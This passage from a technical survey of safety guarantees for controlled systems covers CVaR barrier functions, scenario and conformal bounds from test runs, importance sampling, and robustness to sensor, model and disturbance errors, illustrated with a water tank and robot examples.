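The guarantee is stronger for Gaussian margins than in the general case. A CVaR of at least zero at 5% puts the mean at least 2.063 standard deviations above zero, which limits the failure probability to about 2%. Liao and Yang (2026), in *Response-Aware Risk-Constrained Control Barrier Function With Application to Vehicles*, derive this limit for each step of a controller that keeps heavy vehicles from skidding or rolling over. Their simulations showed no violations, but the limit is weak because, at 20 steps per second, an independent 2% risk at each step gives a 33% chance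 of at least one failure within one second.

To see what CVaR adds to failure probability, take two more tank controllers, C and D. In 98% of runs, both keep the highest level 0.2 below the overflow mark. In the other 2%, C lets the level reach 1.21 and D lets it reach 3. Both have a failure probability of 2% and a VaR of 0.2 at the 5% level. The worst 5% of runs consists of the 2% that fail and another 3% with a margin of 0.2, so CVaR is

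- for C, (2 × (−0.01) + 3 × 0.2)/5 = 0.12
- for D, (2 × (−1.8) + 3 × 0.2)/5 = −0.60

Safe outcomes can still offset floods in the CVaR average. If D kept the level 1.2 below the mark in its ordinary runs, its CVaR would rise to zero and it would pass, although floods would be just as likely and just as deep. An engineer can prevent this by counting every safe outcome as zero before averaging. D then scores −0.72 in both cases.

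### CVaR barrier functions

Ahmadi, Xiong and Ames (2020), in *Risk-Averse Planning via CVaR Barrier Functions*, put CVaR into the discrete barrier condition, in the place where the robust version has the worst disturbance:

CVaR_τ(h(x_{k+1})) ≥ (1 − γ)h(x_k)

For the tank with Gaussian noise and τ = 5%, the condition becomes u ≤ γ(1.2 − x) − 0.238. The last term would be 0.203 for τ = 10%, and it was 0.2 in the worst-case filter for disturbances up to 0.2. Controller A, with γ = 0.2, meets the 5% condition by a margin of only 0.002.

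A safety filter that uses this condition needs a way to compute CVaR for each candidate input. The usual formula is

CVaR_τ(h) = max over s of ( s − E[max(s − h, 0)]/τ )

The best value of s is VaR, and the second term subtracts the average shortfall below VaR in the worst fraction τ of outcomes. If the disturbance has finitely many possible values and both the system and h are linear, the condition becomes a set of linear constraints, and the filter remains a quadratic program. Ahmadi and colleagues give the formula for the opposite tail, which averages the best margins instead of the worst and left them with a harder optimisation problem. In their simulation of a two-legged robot walking past obstacles, the robot entered the unsafe region under a barrier condition on the expected margin but stayed out of it under the CVaR condition.

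### Risk nested over time

The barrier condition covers one step, and Ahmadi and colleagues extend it by induction. From x_1, the CVaR of the margin at step 2 is at least (1 − γ)h(x_1). Taking the CVaR of both sides from x_0 shows that the nested CVaR, or CVaR of a CVaR, is at least (1 − γ)²h(x_0). After k steps, the nested CVaR is at least (1 − γ)^k h(x_0), which is non-negative if x_0 is safe. They call this property CVaR-safety.

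Nested CVaR can be higher or lower than the ordinary CVaR of the final margin. The table shows an example with τ = 10%, in which a valve has a 9% chance of sticking at each of two steps and the final margin is 1 if the tank does not overflow.

| The tank overflows if the valve sticks | Margin in an overflow | Failure probability | Ordinary CVaR | Nested CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at both steps | −1 | 0.8% | 0.84 | −0.62 |
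| at either step | −0.005 | 17% | −0.005 | 0.005 |

In the first row, nesting is far more cautious. Once the valve has stuck, the second step has a CVaR of (9 × (−1) + 1 × 1)/10 = −0.8. This value then has a weight of 90% in the first step's CVaR, although the valve sticks at that step only 9% of the time. In the second row, the risk at each step stays below 10% and the nested CVaR is positive, but the combined risk exceeds 10%.

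A non-negative nested CVaR over k steps therefore guarantees only that the probability of being unsafe at step k is at most 1 − (1 − τ)^k. It also measures only the margin at that step, whereas a safety engineer cares about the smallest margin along the whole trajectory. Under Gaussian noise, Controller A is certain to overflow eventually, even though it is CVaR-safe at 5%.

Nesting makes risk assessments time-consistent. If one plan will look at least as safe as another whatever happens in the first step, nested risk never ranks it as less safe beforehand, whereas ordinary CVaR sometimes does. Liu and Belta (2025), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safe Control of Nonlinear Systems*, use this property for constraints that the input affects only after several steps. They attribute the consistency to the optimisation formula for CVaR, but it comes from the nesting, since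 for continuous distributions that formula gives the same value as the plain tail average.

### Robots among moving obstacles

Han, Vahs and Tumova (2025), in *Risk-Aware Robot Control in Dynamic Environments Using Belief Control Barrier Functions*, compared the mean, VaR and CVaR. A simulated underwater robot had to avoid another vehicle whose uncertain position it represented as a set of samples. The filter computed a cautious lower estimate of the chosen measure, with τ = 10%, and kept that estimate nonnegative. With 200 samples, the robot collided in 54 of 100 runs under the mean, three under VaR and none under CVaR. But under CVaR it failed to reach its goal in time in nine runs, so VaR had the most successes, with 97 compared to 91 for CVaR.

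Using the mean led to more collisions as the number of samples grew, with 72 at 5,000 samples, probably because the lower estimate moved closer to the true mean, which removed an unintended safety margin. In a further test, the other vehicle moved 20% faster than the speed used in the filter. Collisions under VaR rose to 11 in 100, and a version that allowed for such errors reduced them to one.

In crowds, a fixed risk level can leave the filter with no permissible command. To avoid this, the filter in *Safe Navigation in Uncertain Crowded Environments Using Risk Adaptive CVaR Barrier Functions* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses the smallest risk level at each step for which a permissible command exists. It also enlarges the required distance to an obstacle when the obstacle and the robot are approaching each other. With five obstacles, a robot using this filter reached its goal in 91.7%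 of 120 test cases and collided in 5.8%. A conventional CVaR filter with a fixed level of 1% never collided, but it succeeded in only 0.8% of cases because it ran out of permissible commands in almost all the others. Keeping the adaptive risk level but removing the enlarged distance raised collisions to 13.3%, so the enlarged distance accounted for much of the safety.

*DiffCVaR* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) replaced these hand-written rules with reinforcement learning. A network outputs a proposed command, along with a risk level and an extra distance for each nearby obstacle. During training, a CVaR filter forms the last layer. With 20 obstacles, the robot succeeded in 97.0% of 500 runs and collided in 2.6%. The best of the other methods, which trained a filter layer without modelling randomness, succeeded in 83.2% and collided in 16.2%. With 30 obstacles, more than in training, DiffCVaR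 succeeded in 88.2% of runs and collided in 7.8%. The next table shows what each part contributed with 20 obstacles.

| Version | Success | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Learned risk level and distance | 97.0% | 2.6% |
| Fixed risk level, learned distance | 92.0% | 7.6% |
| Learned risk level, fixed distance | 85.4% | 14.0% |
| Both fixed | 84.8% | 14.4% |
| No filter | 80.4% | 19.6% |

A learned risk level made almost no difference unless the distance was learned too.

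These rates are experimental results, and the theoretical guarantee is much weaker. The tests allowed a risk of 0.5 per step, and a successful run took about 69 steps on average, so the guaranteed probability of staying safe for a whole run is practically zero. The filter could also relax its constraints when no command satisfied them. The simulator gave the filter the true distribution of the obstacles' motion, which a real robot would have to estimate.

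### Regret and the worst state reached

A controller that learns while it operates is usually judged by its regret, which is its total cost minus that of a controller designed with full knowledge of the system. If regret grows more slowly than time, the average extra cost per step shrinks to zero. *From self-tuning regulators to reinforcement learning and back again* (2019) warned that regret bounds do not limit temporary worst-case deviations. Ho (2026) proved in *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal* that, for a simple system, low regret does not guarantee any bound on the worst state, and a controller with the best possible bound can still have high regret.

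Consider the system x_{k+1} = ax_k + u_k + w_k, where the state starts at 0, |w_k| ≤ 1, and a is an unknown constant between −Δ and Δ. When Δ = 4, the first disturbance can push the state to 1 without revealing anything about a, because a is multiplied by the initial state of 0. At the next step, the worst a and the worst disturbance can drive the state to a distance of 5 from zero. Ho proves that no controller can guarantee a peak below 1 + Δ. A controller that achieves this bound tracks the interval of values of a that fit the data and computes its input as if a were the midpoint of that interval.

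It is easy to construct a controller with low regret and an unbounded peak. Ho defines cost as the distance from zero and adds test pushes to the optimal controller at times that keep doubling, with sizes that grow like the square root of time. The first large push identifies a, so the controller corrects every later push quickly. Regret after T steps therefore grows only like √T, but the peak grows without limit because the pushes do.

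For the opposite case, let a be 1 and let the disturbance push the state to 0.2, then stop. The optimal controller's range of possible values for a is still −4 to 4, so it uses the midpoint, 0, and applies no correction. The state stays at 0.2, which is consistent with every a from −4 to 6, so the range doesn't narrow. The controller's regret grows by 0.2 at each step forever, although the state never exceeds 0.2.

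Regret is more informative about simpler controllers, such as linear feedback rules, which cannot schedule test pushes. *Implications of Regret on Stability of Linear Dynamical Systems* (2022) proves that if such a rule has at most linear regret, and the costs satisfy certain bounds, the state returns to zero in the long run. Stability does not limit how far the state strays before it returns. *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (2026) describes two systems in which keeping the failure probability very low under two candidate models forces a controller to incur regret that grows in proportion to time.

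### Tail averages compared with set size

CVaR and the size of a reachable set both measure how far disturbances can push a system, but CVaR weights outcomes by their probability and measures how far they go towards F. It therefore gives different values, from −0.08 to 0.92, to the three versions of B, whose reachable sets are equally wide. CVaR also stays finite under Gaussian noise.

CVaR requires knowledge of the tail of the distribution, whereas a reachable set needs only a bound on the disturbance. At τ = 5%, the tail need not be known precisely. The 50% error in the noise's standard deviation that sharply raised A's failure probability lowers its CVaR only from 0.80 to 0.60. CVaR changes so little because the worst 5% of A's levels are nearly all ordinary fluctuations. A one-in-a-million disaster hardly changes their average unless it is enormous, so an engineer who worries about such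 disasters needs a much smaller τ.

Small values of τ require a lot of data. For 95% confidence, the bounds that Han and colleagues use require at least the following numbers of independent samples.

| τ | Samples for VaR | Samples for CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 150 |
| 1% | 299 | 14,979 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 1.5 million |

The CVaR bound also requires a known limit on how negative the margin can be, because samples cannot rule out outcomes worse than those observed.

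In *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) show that estimates based on counting violations or averaging the tail also break down during training when violations are rare. They instead use the cost's mean and variance, which can be estimated from every run. By Cantelli's inequality, the probability that a cost lies k or more standard deviations above its mean is at most 1/(1 + k²), whatever its distribution. This bound is conservative, since a 5% limit requires k = 4.36, compared with 1.645 for a Gaussian. *BCPPO* (2026) keeps the limit on mean cost and adds a penalty for actions when several separately trained networks disagree about their cost. It does not treat this disagreement as a probability.

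Engineers can also use both kinds of measure, one after the other. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) limits the CVaR of the total cost during training, then checks the finished controller with reachability analysis.

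## Safety guarantees estimated from test runs

A failure probability calculated from a noise model is only as accurate as the model. An engineer can instead run the controller many times, on the real machine or in a simulator, count the failures and calculate how high the failure probability could still be. This method needs no formula for the noise and no access to the network's weights, but the runs must be independent and take place under the same conditions as later use.

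### Counting clean runs

Suppose a controller fails in a fraction ε of runs. The chance that N independent runs all succeed is (1 − ε)^N, which falls to 5% when

N = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − ε) ≈ 3/ε

If a controller completes N test runs without a failure, its failure probability is below about 3/N at 95% confidence. Showing that the probability is below one in a thousand takes 2,995 runs without a failure, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million. At one minute per run on a real machine, three million runs take almost six years.

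The bound involves both the controller's failure probability and a 5% risk that an unrepresentative sample makes the bound too low. For example, controller B of the water tank, with its target at 0.8, overflows in about 6% of 50-step runs, but a batch of 100 runs has a 0.2% chance of containing no overflow. An engineer who got such a batch would put the failure probability at 3% or less, half its true value, without having made a mistake.

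Reducing the risk of being misled takes relatively few extra runs, because N grows only logarithmically as that risk shrinks. Cutting the risk from 5% to 10^−16 takes 12 times as many runs, while using those extra runs to lower the bound on the failure probability would reduce it only by a factor of 12.

If k of the N runs fail, the bound at confidence 1 − β is the ε that solves

Σ_{i=0}^{k} C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^{N−i} = β

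where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. The left side is the chance of seeing k failures or fewer. At 95% confidence, one failure gives a bound of about 4.7/N and two give 6.3/N.

The engineer has to choose the controller and the number of runs before testing. Suppose ten controllers each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on any run, and each is tested 2,995 times. The chance that at least one of them has no failures is 40%, so the stated confidence is too high if the engineer picks a controller because it passed.

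### The scenario approach

Engineers often need to choose a number, such as the height of the tank's wall. The ideal wall is the lowest one that the water never tops under any disturbance. The scenario approach, which Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi proposed in 2006, solves an easier problem by replacing "any disturbance" with N sampled runs. The solution is then the highest water level in any of those runs.

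If a wall is as high as the highest peak in N test runs, a new run under the same conditions will top it with probability 1/(N + 1) on average, because each of the N + 1 runs is equally likely to have the highest peak. At 95% confidence, at most about 3/N of future runs will top the wall. The same bound applies to a wall whose height was fixed beforehand and that no test run topped. It takes more runs to reach the same bound when more numbers are fitted to the data. For a range of levels with both ends taken from the data, the bound is 4.7/N.

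An engineer can also build a lower wall by ignoring the k highest peaks, and the formula with k failures then applies. With 2,995 runs, ignoring the ten highest peaks raises the bound from 0.1% to 0.57%.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses the same ranking argument. The engineer first chooses a score that is higher for worse runs, such as the peak level or the largest error of a forecast. After n calibration runs, the engineer sorts the scores and takes as the bound

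q = the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score

where the brackets mean rounding up. The score of a new run is then at most q with probability at least 1 − α. The proof is that the new score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. This requires the runs to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, which independent runs under identical conditions always satisfy. The rank must not exceed n, so 99% coverage takes at least 99 runs and 99.9% takes at least 999.

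The probability 1 − α is an average over new runs and over calibration samples. An engineer has only one calibration sample, which may be unrepresentative. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) therefore uses a stricter guarantee, which holds with a stated confidence for the set computed from that sample.

In *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025) planned a path for a simplified car past three obstacles and computed, for each time step, a set of states from which the car could still finish safely. They trained a network to steer towards the centre of the next set. For each of three starting regions, they simulated 1,000 runs with random disturbances and scored each run by how far it strayed outside a series of safe boxes. Every score was zero. The rank for 99.9% is ⌈1001 × 0.999⌉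 = 1000, so the score at that rank, q, was also zero, and they certified future runs as safe "at 99.9% confidence".

A controller that failed in one run in a thousand would have a 37% chance of passing this test. The 99.9% figure is an average over repetitions of the whole procedure, including those in which some run fails and q is above zero. The stricter calculation gives a failure probability of at most 0.3% at 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to one in a million at the same confidence would require three million runs, which would have taken less than a day because each simulated run took about 0.025 seconds.

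### Shifting the threshold of a learned value function

Either method can correct a learned safety certificate, such as the faulty one for the braking car, ĥ = 1 − p − 0.45v². An engineer draws starting positions and speeds at random between 0 and 1, keeps those with ĥ ≥ 0, and simulates full braking from each. About 2% of the cars hit the wall, so the engineer raises the threshold, counting only starts with ĥ ≥ δ as safe, and tests again.

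| Threshold δ | Crashes, speeds spread evenly from 0 to 1 | Crashes, all cars at speed 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 9.1% |
| 0.03 | 0.26% | 3.8% |
| 0.04 | 0.06% | 2.0% |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows what a sampled guarantee leaves out. With δ = 0.04, about one in 1,600 starts ends in a crash when the test speeds are evenly spread, but one in 50 does if every car later arrives at full speed. The guarantee covers a random start from the distribution that the engineer sampled, not every start, and it no longer applies when the traffic changes.

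*Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023) applies this correction to a learned value function for three cars that must avoid each other, a system with nine state variables. Their earlier method raised the threshold until no sampled start led to a collision, so a single bad state could force them to discard a large region. The new method tolerates k failures and calculates ε from the formula above. Lowering the guaranteed safety level from 99.999% to 99.974% increased the volume of the certified set from 0.56 to 0.81. They set β to 10^−16, so even if they tried 1,000 thresholds chosen in advance, the chance that any of the bounds was wrong would be at most 10^−13.

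They also proved that split conformal prediction, the version described here, is a special case of the scenario approach. The two methods give the same bound when the conformal score is the negative of a run's smallest safety margin.

Changing the threshold doesn't help much when the learned function is poor. Lin and Bansal found no threshold that gave 99.99% safety for a rocket that had to land without entering no-go zones. They retrained the function on simulated outcomes, weighting overestimates of a state's safety 1,000 times as heavily as underestimates. The certified volume rose from zero to 0.19.

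### Disturbances with an unknown distribution

A barrier certificate can make the guarantee hold for every start in a set, leaving only the disturbances to chance. The supermartingale certificates for random systems need the distribution of the noise. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, replace it with M recorded disturbances. They assume that the model f is known and search for a polynomial h that satisfies the discrete barrier condition at every safe state for each of the recorded disturbances. If h has m adjustable coefficients, the scenario approach requires

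M ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + m)

where δ is now the risk of a misleading sample. For ε = 1%, δ = 0.1% and a polynomial with 15 coefficients, this comes to 4,382 disturbances. From any state with h > 0, the system then stays in that set for one step with probability at least 1 − ε, and for k steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^k, provided that successive disturbances are independent.

In the first example, the safe states form a disc. A conventional method that allowed for every possible disturbance certified 45% of the disc with a polynomial of degree 8 and nothing with lower degrees, while the sampled method worked with degree 4.

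| ε | Share of the disc certified | Guaranteed safety over 5 steps | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86% | 3% | 3.5 s |
| 10% | 69% | 59% | 9.6 s |
| 5% | 67% | 77% | 29 s |
| 1% | 65% | 95% | 463 s |

The guarantee weakens quickly as the horizon grows. With ε = 1%, it drops to 61% after 50 steps. Wu and colleagues found no certificate for a jet engine model even with ε = 99%, because h still had to withstand the most extreme disturbance in the sample.

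Their alternative requires the barrier condition to hold only on average over the sample, plus a margin for sampling error. It produced a bound for the jet engine, but the bound covers only one step and holds for each state separately. In the first example, not knowing the distribution raised the allowed increase in the certificate's expected value from 0.0007 to 0.0107 per step, and almost all of the 0.0107 was the margin.

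If the dynamics are also unknown, the errors of a learned model can take the place of the disturbances. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) fits a neural network to the dynamics, bounds its errors with conformal prediction and uses these bounds in a finite-horizon reachability calculation.

### Adjusting the threshold during operation

Successive states of one run are not exchangeable, so the ranking argument does not apply to them. Adaptive conformal inference works without it by correcting itself after each mistake. At step t it uses a quantile of the past errors at level 1 − α_t and then updates

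α_{t+1} = α_t + λ(α − err_t)

where err_t is 1 if the latest error exceeded the bound and 0 otherwise. With a target of α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, a miss lowers α_t by 0.04, which makes the bound more cautious, and a hit raises it by 0.01. One miss therefore offsets four hits, and the long-run share of misses cannot exceed 20%.

In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) use this rule to decide when a safety filter should take over. Their filter estimates the safety value of the proposed action from camera images, subtracts the current error bound and switches to a learned safe policy if the result is too low. They compared it with a fixed-threshold filter on a simulated car that had to pass two obstacles. The table gives the average number of steps per run, out of about 600, in which the learned safety value was below 0.1.

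| Car's behaviour | No filter | Fixed threshold | Adaptive filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Random changes in speed | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Random changes in steering | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Both | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |

A harder task, with movable obstacles, had a different limit on the learned safety value. The value was below that limit in 140 of every 1,000 steps with the fixed threshold and in 20 with the adaptive filter at α = 0.1. The car reached 0.8 goals per run with the adaptive filter, 1.2 with the fixed threshold and 5.9 with no filter.

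These counts rely on the learned value function, whose accuracy is in doubt, and Huriot and colleagues report no collision rates. The guarantee also relies on that function. It limits how often the learned value turns out lower than predicted, and it would hold even if the function were useless, because enough misses force the filter to hand over control. *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn* (2026) likens such guarantees to regret bounds, which do not limit how bad the worst moment of a run can be either. All the misses could fall in the few steps when the car is next to an obstacle.

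### Reachable actions of a camera-guided robot

Sampling also helps where set propagation fails. A robot that acts on camera images has a large vision network, and a zonotope passed through all its layers becomes too loose to be useful. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training*, studied a simulated robot arm whose camera may have shifted slightly on its mount. They left the vision network unchanged and compressed its output to 32 numbers. They applied set-based training, which penalises the width of the output set, only to the small network that turns those numbers into commands.

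The guarantee comes from conformal prediction. For each of 200 starting situations, the researchers drew one random camera shift of up to 1 degree about each axis and up to 1 millimetre along it. The score was the largest change the shift caused in any motion command over 16 recorded states. The 99% bound is the 199th smallest of the 200 scores. They trained each version three times on a task in which the arm puts a bowl in a drawer and closes the drawer.

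| Training method | Median 99% bound on the change in commands |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.191 |
| Matching outputs for shifted and unshifted images | 0.201 |
| Adversarial training | 0.138 |
| Set-based training | 0.111 |

The bounds held in 99% to 100% of cases when tested on 100 further situations. But with 200 calibration runs, there is a 5% chance that the true coverage is below 97.7%.

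A policy that ignored the camera would have a bound of zero, so Huang and colleagues also required a success rate of at least 85%, both with and without camera shifts. Set-based training met this requirement in all three training runs, and adversarial training met it in two. The evidence from other tasks is weaker. In a comparison on ten tasks, with one training run each, set-based training met the requirement on three tasks and ordinary training with altered images met it on one. On the task where both met it, the set-based bound was slightly larger.

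The bound limits how much a camera shift can change the commands in a given situation, but not where the arm ends up after many altered commands, so it does not bound the probability of a collision. To bound that probability, an engineer would have to score complete runs by their distance from the obstacles.

### Failures too rare to count

Counting becomes impractical when failures are very rare. Importance sampling makes them common in the simulation and corrects for this afterwards. The engineer draws disturbances from a distribution q that produces many failures, instead of the true distribution p, and gives each failure x the weight

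w(x) = p(x)/q(x)

as *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) sets out. The average weight, counting runs without a failure as zero, estimates the true failure probability.

Once the tank has settled under controller A, its level varies around 0 and has about a 2 in 10^10 chance of being above the overflow mark at any given moment. Estimating this probability to within 10% by counting overflows would take more than 400 billion samples. If the engineer moves the mean of the sampling distribution to 1.2, half the samples overflow, and about 700 are enough.

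Unlike counting runs, this more efficient method requires a noise model. The weights contain p, so the engineer needs the true density of the disturbances, including its tail.

The sampling distribution can also miss a kind of failure. Suppose the tank also fails at a level of −1.2, where a pump runs dry. This doubles the failure probability, but samples centred on 1.2 practically never fall that low, so the estimate would settle at half the true value and look precise. If one such sample did occur, its weight would be about 2 × 10^25 and it would dominate the estimate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes how a sampling distribution that neglects some failures leads to extreme weights and unreliable estimates.

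Adaptive methods look for a good q in stages. The cross-entropy method starts with an easier event, such as the level passing 0.4, fits q to the samples in which it occurs, and then raises the threshold. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) notes that the estimates become less stable when there are several separate failure regions. A newer adaptive method, in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025), gave accurate estimates in numerical tests for probabilities between 10^−2 and 10^−5. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) develops finite-sample bounds on the sampling error, but bounds of this kind usually require a limit on the size of the weights.

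Adaptive stress testing instead searches for the most likely way for a system to fail. It trains a second reinforcement learning agent to choose the disturbances and rewards it for causing a failure with the most probable disturbances it can find. For controller A, the most likely failure comes from a sequence of growing disturbances that ends with 0.22, 0.28, 0.35 and 0.43. An engineer can see from this sequence what to guard against, but the likelihood of one sequence is not the total probability of failure. If the agent finds no failure, it may have searched badly. Manganaris and colleagues therefore class such searches for counterexamples as weaker evidence than verification.

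### Reachable sets that hold most trajectories

A reachable set estimated from samples usually contains most, but not all, of the states that the system reaches. Its size depends on the share of those states that the engineer wants it to contain. The table shows the central range of settled water levels under Gaussian noise.

| Share of levels | Controller A | Controller B, target 1 |
|---|---|---|
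| 80% | −0.25 to 0.25 | 0.83 to 1.17 |
| 90% | −0.32 to 0.32 | 0.78 to 1.22 |
| 99% | −0.50 to 0.50 | 0.66 to 1.34 |
| 99.9% | −0.63 to 0.63 | 0.56 to 1.44 |

B's range is narrower than A's in every row, so ranking the controllers by size still puts the wrong one first. B's 80% range stays below the overflow mark, although B overflows 6.7% of the time. An 80% range below the mark guarantees only that the level is above the mark at most 20% of the time. These ranges also apply to one moment at a time. To cover 99% of whole runs, the engineer has to calibrate on the largest deviation in each run.

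In *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026) point out that an estimated set can hold nearly all the probability and still miss a thin, distant region, which may be the part that touches an obstacle. They found that, in the worst case, the number of samples needed to recover the whole set to within a distance r grows like (e^{LT}/r)^n, where n is the number of state variables, T the horizon and L a limit on how fast neighbouring trajectories separate. If the starting set has a radius of 10r and LT = 1, their formula gives a minimum of 200 samples for 95% confidence with two state variables and seven million with six. By comparison, 299 runs are enough to find a level that at least 99% of runs stay below, at the same confidence and for any number of state variables.

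Liu and colleagues found that halving the error took about 12 times as many samples for a simulated robot arm with two joints and 65 times as many for one with four. Choosing the starting states adversarially, to push the edge of the set outwards, reduced these factors to about 7 and 23.

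## When the sensors, the model or the disturbance bound are wrong

Nearly every guarantee described so far assumes that the controller knows the exact state, the model describes the system correctly, and the disturbances stay within their bound or follow their assumed distribution. These assumptions can fail because sensors drift, pumps wear out and storms exceed the forecast.

The table shows how one small fault of each kind affects the water tank under controller A and under the repaired version of B, with its target at 0.8. "Highest level" is the upper limit on the water level under bounded disturbances. "Overflow" is the chance under Gaussian noise that the settled level is above the 1.2 mark at a given moment.

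| Fault | A: highest level | A: overflow | B: highest level | B: overflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 2 in 10^10 | 1.20 | 0.13% |
| Sensor reads 0.1 too low | 1.10 | 5 in 10^9 | 1.30 | 1.2% |
| Pump moves 10% less water than commanded | 1.11 | 1 in 10^9 | 1.24 | 0.19% |
| Disturbances 25% larger | 1.25 | 3 in 10^7 | 1.30 | 0.8% |

Reachable sets, barrier certificates and worst-case values classify a controller as either safe or unsafe. A's margin of 0.2 absorbs the first two faults but not the third. B has no margin, so any of the three faults changes its result from safe to unsafe.

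Failure probability and CVaR change gradually instead. With the faulty sensor, B's CVaR at 5% falls from 0.12 to 0.02, and it stays positive under all three faults. But an engineer who calculated these numbers from the wrong assumptions gets no sign that they have changed.

Test runs on the real machine already include its sensor errors and true dynamics, so a bound based on them remains valid as long as neither changes. It is no longer valid if a sensor starts to drift after the tests. A bound based on simulator runs is affected by any errors in the simulator.

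### A disturbance larger than planned

Suppose a safety filter keeps ḣ ≥ −γh according to its model, and an unplanned disturbance lowers ḣ by up to d:

ḣ ≥ −γh − d

Let g = h + d/γ. Since d/γ is constant, g changes at the same rate as h, so

ġ ≥ −γh − d = −γg

This is the ordinary barrier inequality with g in place of h, and the earlier proof gives g(t) ≥ e^{−γt}g(0). In terms of h,

h(t) ≥ −d/γ + e^{−γt}(h(0) + d/γ)

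The last term decays to zero, so in the long run h is at least −d/γ. If h starts at or above 0, it never falls below −d/γ.

The object should stay at least 3 metres along the track, so h = x − 3. If γ is 1 per second and a disturbance pushes the object towards the 3-metre line at an extra 0.2 metres per second, it can end up at most 0.2 metres past the line. If γ is 3 per second, the limit is about 0.07 metres.

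*Input-to-state safety* is the general form of this property. *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2021) defines it using a set for each disturbance size δ. The sets grow with δ, starting from the original safe set at δ = 0. The system is input-to-state safe if it stays in the set for δ as long as disturbances are no larger than δ. *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (2018) introduced barrier functions for proving this. The "input" is the disturbance, not the control input, so *Inverse Optimal Safety Filters* (2021) prefers the term "disturbance-to-state safety". That paper traces the idea back to control designs from 2006.

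The robust barrier condition needs a bound on the disturbance before the filter can run, but here the filter runs without one. The formula then gives the resulting loss of safety for each value of d.

The number d/γ is the distance by which the invariant set grows, so it reintroduces a measure of set size into the barrier framework. Unlike volume, it measures growth only towards the unsafe states. An engineer who expects pushes of up to 0.2 metres per second can set the safe boundary 0.2 metres in front of the real hazard.

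The tank filters allowed for disturbances of up to 0.2. If the disturbance stays at 0.25, then by the formula the level can exceed the mark by 0.05/γ, which is 0.06 for γ = 0.9, 0.1 for γ = 0.5 and 0.25 for γ = 0.2. The filter with γ = 0.2 seemed the most cautious earlier, when it kept the tank nearly empty in calm conditions, but it allows the largest overshoot because it corrects the level most weakly once it is too high.

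If the disturbance enters through the same channel as the input, as when a motor delivers u + d, an extra push can shrink the enlargement. Write a = gᵀ∇h for the effect of the input on h, and add a/ε to the filtered command for some constant ε > 0. The push raises ḣ by |a|²/ε, while the disturbance lowers it by at most |a|d. Completing the square gives

|a|²/ε − |a|d ≥ −εd²/4

so the long-run limit becomes h ≥ −εd²/(4γ). For the object on the track with γ = 1, choosing ε = 10 adds a push of 0.1 metres per second and halves the worst overshoot to 0.1 metres. In calm conditions the object then stops 0.1 metres short of the line. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) applies a design of this type to humanoid robots.

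The bound fails when the disturbance is too large for the actuators. *Barrier States Theory for Safety-Critical Multi-Objective Control* (2023) notes for a related method that safety may no longer be guaranteed beyond a certain disturbance size. At p = 0.5 and v = 1, the car braking before a wall has h = 0 and needs full braking, so it has no spare force to counter even a small disturbance. If the brakes are 10% weaker than the model predicts, h keeps falling, no command can raise it again, and the car hits the wall at a speed of 0.32.

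### A wrong state estimate

A safety filter that receives a wrong state checks the barrier inequality in the wrong place. Measurement-robust control barrier functions demand enough slack at the estimated state x̂ to cover every true state within the estimation error e. Let c(x, u) = ∇h·(f + gu) + α(h), so that the usual condition is c(x, u) ≥ 0. Suppose the part of c without u changes by at most L₁ per unit of distance between states, and the coefficient of u by at most L₂. The filter then requires

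c(x̂, u) ≥ (L₁ + L₂|u|)e

which implies c(x, u) ≥ 0 at the true state. For the tank filter with γ = 0.5 and readings that may be wrong by 0.1, the largest permitted input drops from 0.4 − 0.5x̂ to 0.35 − 0.5x̂. The resting level under B drops from 0.8 to 0.7.

The term |u| appears because measurement error also makes the command's effect on h uncertain. If L₂e is larger than the effect of the input on h, a stronger command makes the outcome less certain, and there may be no command that satisfies the condition. The |u| term makes the constraint nonlinear, but *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) shows that it is a second-order cone constraint, so the filter's optimisation problem stays convex.

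The method needs a true bound on e. For a network that estimates the state from camera images, the 2020 paper relates the worst error to how densely the training data cover the states. In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021), Cosner, Singletary and colleagues combined the condition with backup manoeuvres and tested it on a Segway that estimated its state with a stereo camera. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) allows a separate bound for each state variable, but still takes the bounds as given.

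### Estimation-aware reachability

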